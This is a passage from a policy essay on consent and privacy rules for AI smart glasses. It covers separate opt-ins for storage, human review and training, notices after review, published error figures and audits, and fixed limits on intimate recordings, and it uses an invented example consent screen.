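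#### No loss of unrelated features

If a customer refuses a use of their recordings, the company should withdraw only the features that can't work without that use. A parking reminder needs to store a picture, but no contractor needs to look at it. Voice commands don't need human review or long-term storage, and Engadget reports that wearers in the European Union can already refuse to let Meta store their voice recordings.

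A company can easily evade this rule by designing a feature to depend on stored recordings and then calling the storage necessary. A regulator would have to judge whether the company could reasonably have built the feature another way, and would need technical staff to do so.

#### Fresh consent for new uses

A company should ask for consent again when it wants to use recordings for a different product, or to let people review recordings that only software has handled. Google did something similar in 2019, when it asked existing users to confirm their choice before human review resumed. The drawback is that many people won't reply, and the company will have to leave their old recordings out of the new use. Asking again for every new version of a model would be tiresome and pointless.

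#### Notice after a review

If people were notified when a reviewer saw their recording, they could check what it contained and reconsider their permission. They might also discover that the glasses had recorded by mistake. The notices need not be frequent. If a company reviewed one in a thousand recordings at random, a wearer who made ten a day would receive about four notices a year.

To notify a user that a recording was reviewed, a company normally has to keep the recording linked to the user's account, a link it might otherwise remove to protect the user. The company could avoid this by giving each recording a random number and storing a copy of the number on the user's phone. It could then publish the numbers of reviewed recordings, and the app could check for a match. The notice should give the recording's date and type but not display it, since it may show someone else undressed.

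### A consent screen before and after

Both of these screens are invented. The first bundles everything into one agreement:

> **Make your glasses even better**
>
> Help improve your ExampleCo experience. We may use information from your glasses to develop and improve our products and services. See our Privacy Policy to learn more.
>
> [Continue]

The second offers separate choices, with no answer selected in advance:

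> **Three choices about your recordings**
>
> Your assistant will answer your questions whatever you choose.
>
> **Keep my pictures so that I can look back at them?** We keep them for 30 days. If you say no, picture reminders won't work. [Yes] [No]
>
> **Let people look at or listen to my recordings?** Our staff, and contractors at LabelCo in Kenya, check some recordings for mistakes. The glasses sometimes record by accident, so people could see or hear something private. [Yes] [No]
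>
> **Let software learn from my recordings?** We'd use them only for the assistant on these glasses. If you change your mind, we can't remove what it has already learned. [Yes] [No]
>
> Before people check recordings or software learns from them, we use software to discard recordings of other people, but it misses some.
>
> You can change your answers under Privacy. If you switch to No, we delete the recordings we kept for that use.

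Buyers learn from the opening line that the product will still work if they refuse. Some visitors in the cookie research wrongly feared that refusing would block them from the site, and a buyer who has just paid for glasses has more to lose. The storage question includes the one real drawback of refusing, so buyers can decide whether the reminders are worth having their pictures kept.

Human review and training now have separate questions, so a buyer can agree to training and refuse human review. In the human review question, the company names the contractor and the country and acknowledges that accidents happen. If it has counted its intimate recordings, it could give the number instead of writing "something private." In the training question, it limits the use to one product and warns that the effect is permanent.

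The line about other people is there because the buyer can't consent for them. It could also matter to the buyer legally. According to PPC Land, Hamburg's data protection commissioner concluded that a wearer who leaves AI training on shares responsibility with Meta for data about the people recorded. If other regulators agree, many European wearers have taken on a legal duty through a setting they never opened.

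The last line fixes two faults that the Hamburg investigators found in Meta's app. Withdrawing permission for voice storage stopped new recordings but left the old ones in place. Deleting the chat history left the same questions in a separate voice log, which wearers had to clear from another menu.

The new screen has about 140 words, compared with 32 on the old one. At an ordinary reading speed, it takes roughly 35 seconds to read instead of 8, and plenty of people will skip it. Regulators could therefore test what buyers understand, without prescribing the wording. A company might show its screen to 200 buyers and ask them the next day whether a person could see their pictures. If the rule required 80% to answer correctly, the margin of error would be between five and six percentage points, which is small enough to identify a screen that nobody understands.

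### What companies should publish

A company can't tell users on a consent screen how often something goes wrong unless it has counted. Companies could publish these figures every year, but they would depend heavily on how each company counts.

| Subject | Useful figure | Figure that could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Number of recordings reviewed, and share of users with at least one reviewed that year | Share of all recordings |
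| False activations | Number per device per month, including an estimate of undetected ones | Only those the software recognised |
| Filtering failures | Share of pictures with people in them that still show someone recognisable | Share of all pictures |
| Reviewers | Each employer and country | "Service providers" |
| Retention | Longest period for recordings, transcripts, labels and test sets | Period for recordings alone |

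A hypothetical company that reviews 1,000 pictures a day, 200 of them showing people, and fails to blur the people in 10 could report a failure rate of 1% of all pictures or 5% of pictures showing people. Only the 5% rate describes the risk to a person in a picture.

To measure these failures, somebody has to look at the pictures, which creates more human review. The sample can be fairly small. To estimate a failure rate of about 5% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, a company needs roughly 1,825 pictures that show people:

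1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 1,825

A company could use pictures from users who had allowed human review, provided their homes and habits were similar enough to those of other users. It would need about the same number of additional pictures for each group it wanted to report on separately, such as children.

Wearers currently have trouble learning even who receives their data. *The Dutch data protection authority's tests of six AI camera glasses* reports that the makers did not tell users which AI models handled their data or which companies received it. One pair sent data to a server in China, although the app's privacy statement named Singapore. For most users, it would be enough to know which contractor employs the workers and in which country. A company might object that naming its contractors would expose their workers to harassment, but that is a reason to withhold office addresses,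 not the contractor's name.

The Chinese server also shows why an independent auditor should check the figures. Outsiders can sometimes trace where a device sends data, but they can't see how a company picks recordings or who opens them. An auditor would need access to the company's logs and should interview reviewers without their managers present, which the reviewers' contracts would have to allow. A published audit might have settled some of the dispute between Sama and Meta. An auditor that the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, so a regulator should at least approve the choice.

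### Objections to opt-in rules

#### People will stop reading

Under an opt-in rule, a company has to ask for consent only if it wants to use customers' recordings for review or training. When companies do ask, the extra consent screens could train people to tap through faster. Visitors to the German shopping website spent only four or five seconds on a simple cookie notice, so they probably wouldn't read a longer one carefully.

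Companies that want recordings could ask for permission when the reason is obvious to the user. If the assistant gives the forecast for the wrong city and the user complains, the app could ask whether a person may listen to that one request. A rule could also stop companies from asking again for a year after someone says no, since repeated requests wear people down.

#### Rarer accents will suffer

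If few people opt in, speech recognition may get worse for people with accents that are already underrepresented. In a 2025 survey cited by PPC Land, only 7% of German Meta users wanted Meta to use their data for AI. The survey was not about glasses, and people may answer a setup screen differently, but 7% is a reasonable pessimistic estimate of the opt-in rate.

Suppose a million people own the glasses and 1% of them speak a particular dialect. At a 7% opt-in rate, 700 of those 10,000 speakers would opt in. If each gave ten commands a day, they would produce about 2.6 million recordings a year, enough to occupy nearly twelve full-time reviewers who each check 1,000 clips a shift. If only 100 owners spoke the dialect, seven would opt in, and the company would learn very little about how the others talk.

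The objection is therefore serious for small groups, but collecting from everyone doesn't reliably help them either. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate was 35% for Black American speakers and 19% for white speakers. Amazon, Apple and Google had all used people to review customers' recordings without an opt-in. That review may have narrowed the gap, but it hadn't closed it. A company that wants to serve a small group well should recruit and pay speakers from it, which also lets the company check that it has enough of them.

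#### Small firms can't afford it

Evidence on cost is limited. ICO (2025) described its draft impact assessment for the connected products guidance as "not an exhaustive assessment", and the consultation drew only 13 respondents (ICO, *Consultation on draft guidance on consumer Internet of Things products and services*). Separate consent switches and a plain sentence of disclosure are cheap for a company designing a new app. They cost more for a company whose storage system doesn't track the permitted uses of each recording, though such a company would also struggle to honour a deletion request.

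Independent audits are expensive, and a startup with a few thousand customers could reasonably publish simple counts instead. The threshold for requiring an audit should depend on how much a company records rather than how many people it employs. A firm with ten employees can sell pendants that record continuously, and its customers' conversations are as private as those of a larger firm's customers.

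#### Disabled users will lose out

Smart glasses can be especially valuable to people who can't see well. Meta donated 15,000 pairs to visually impaired adults in Ireland in July 2026, according to PPC Land. Bitkom wants accessibility to be a binding test when authorities assess these devices, and it prefers education and better product design to bans. The glasses' value to people who can't see well is a strong argument against banning them or automatically blurring every face before the assistant can describe the scene.

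The devices' benefit to blind people is a much weaker argument against asking for consent before human review, because a blind wearer can get an answer about a letter without letting a contractor read it later. Soares reports that Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission has said the devices' benefits for disabled people don't exempt them from EU law. Blind wearers may also need more protection than others, since they can't check by looking whether a picture shows a bank statement.

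The consent screen has to work with a screen reader and by voice, with the same choices in both. The rules should not restrict human help that the wearer requests. Be My Eyes, for example, connects blind people with sighted volunteers by video call, and a wearer who calls a volunteer wants a person to look.

### Limits that apply whatever the user clicks

Some critics think consent is a bad way to protect people, even with better consent screens. They want the law to restrict what companies collect and who may see it, even if the user has agreed to more. People can't foresee what a device will record, companies design the screens, and bystanders never see them. We don't ask passengers to consent to faulty brakes, and few people would want car safety to depend on how carefully each person reads.

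Several groups have asked for protections of this kind, though mostly against secret recording or facial recognition. In the announcement of its criminal complaint, HateAid calls for binding "Safety by Design" rules so that nobody can film people without their knowledge. In a letter published by the Consumer Federation of America (2026), 64 American organisations argue that facial recognition in Meta's glasses would harm people "whether they consent" or not. This argument applies only partly to human review. A stranger with facial recognition can find someone's home regardless of what that person agreed to, but being seen by a reviewer may not harm someone who freely accepted it.

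CNIL's compendium includes a limit that applies more directly to assistant captures. The European authorities' former advisory body wrote in 2014 that companies should in theory delete raw sensor data as soon as they have extracted what they need. For the supermarket photograph, this would mean deleting the picture once the assistant had identified the jars. The compendium also notes that several jurisdictions prohibit keeping data "just in case" it becomes useful, a description that fits a large store of pictures kept for future training.

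Fixed limits have drawbacks too. They can stop people from donating recordings they want to share, such as those of an endangered dialect. Lawmakers have to define terms such as "intimate", and software has to detect the recordings that fit those definitions. Limits can also be too weak. A law that simply allowed companies to review 0.2% of recordings could deny customers the chance to refuse a practice that many of them dislike.

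The industry mainly objects to bans on the product. Bitkom's *Träger von Smart Glasses nicht unter Generalverdacht stellen* (2026) accepts that secret recordings must be prevented as far as possible but opposes a blanket ban. This objection hardly applies to limits on what a company does with recordings, because people could still wear the glasses.

The two approaches give different results for accidental and intimate recordings. In this table, the wearer has opted in to human review after reading a clear screen.

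| Recording | Under consent rules alone | Under fixed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental picture of the wearer undressing | A reviewer may see it | The company deletes it once it detects the accident or the nudity |
| Accidental picture of the wearer's partner undressing | A reviewer may see it, though the partner never agreed | The company deletes it |
| Deliberate question about a rash on the wearer's chest | A reviewer may see it | Nobody sees it, even if the wearer would like to help |

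Limits are clearly better for the accidental pictures. Nobody chose to take them, so the company had no right to expect them, and limits also protect the partner. A company may still need to study accidents to prevent them, but it can delete the picture and study the sound that set off the glasses, using recordings from users who have agreed.

The picture of the rash is a harder case. Doctors sometimes find skin conditions more difficult to recognise on dark skin, and a wearer with dark skin might want the assistant to learn from the picture. A general opt-in from six months earlier is poor evidence that the wearer wants this, but a ban would prevent it even for those who do. The law could prohibit review of intimate pictures by default and let the wearer release a particular one after seeing it, provided nobody else is in it. Most people won't bother to do this, but the company can pay volunteers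 for the other pictures it needs.

Whichever approach lawmakers choose, software will miss some intimate recordings and reviewers will see them. A reviewer who opens one should be able to stop at once, delete it and add it to the published count without losing pay for an unfinished task. Recordings of a possible assault need an exception, because immediate deletion could destroy evidence. Amazon's reviewers were reportedly told in 2019 that it wasn't the company's job to interfere. Under a better rule, reviewers would send such recordings to a small trained team that could decide whether to call the police.
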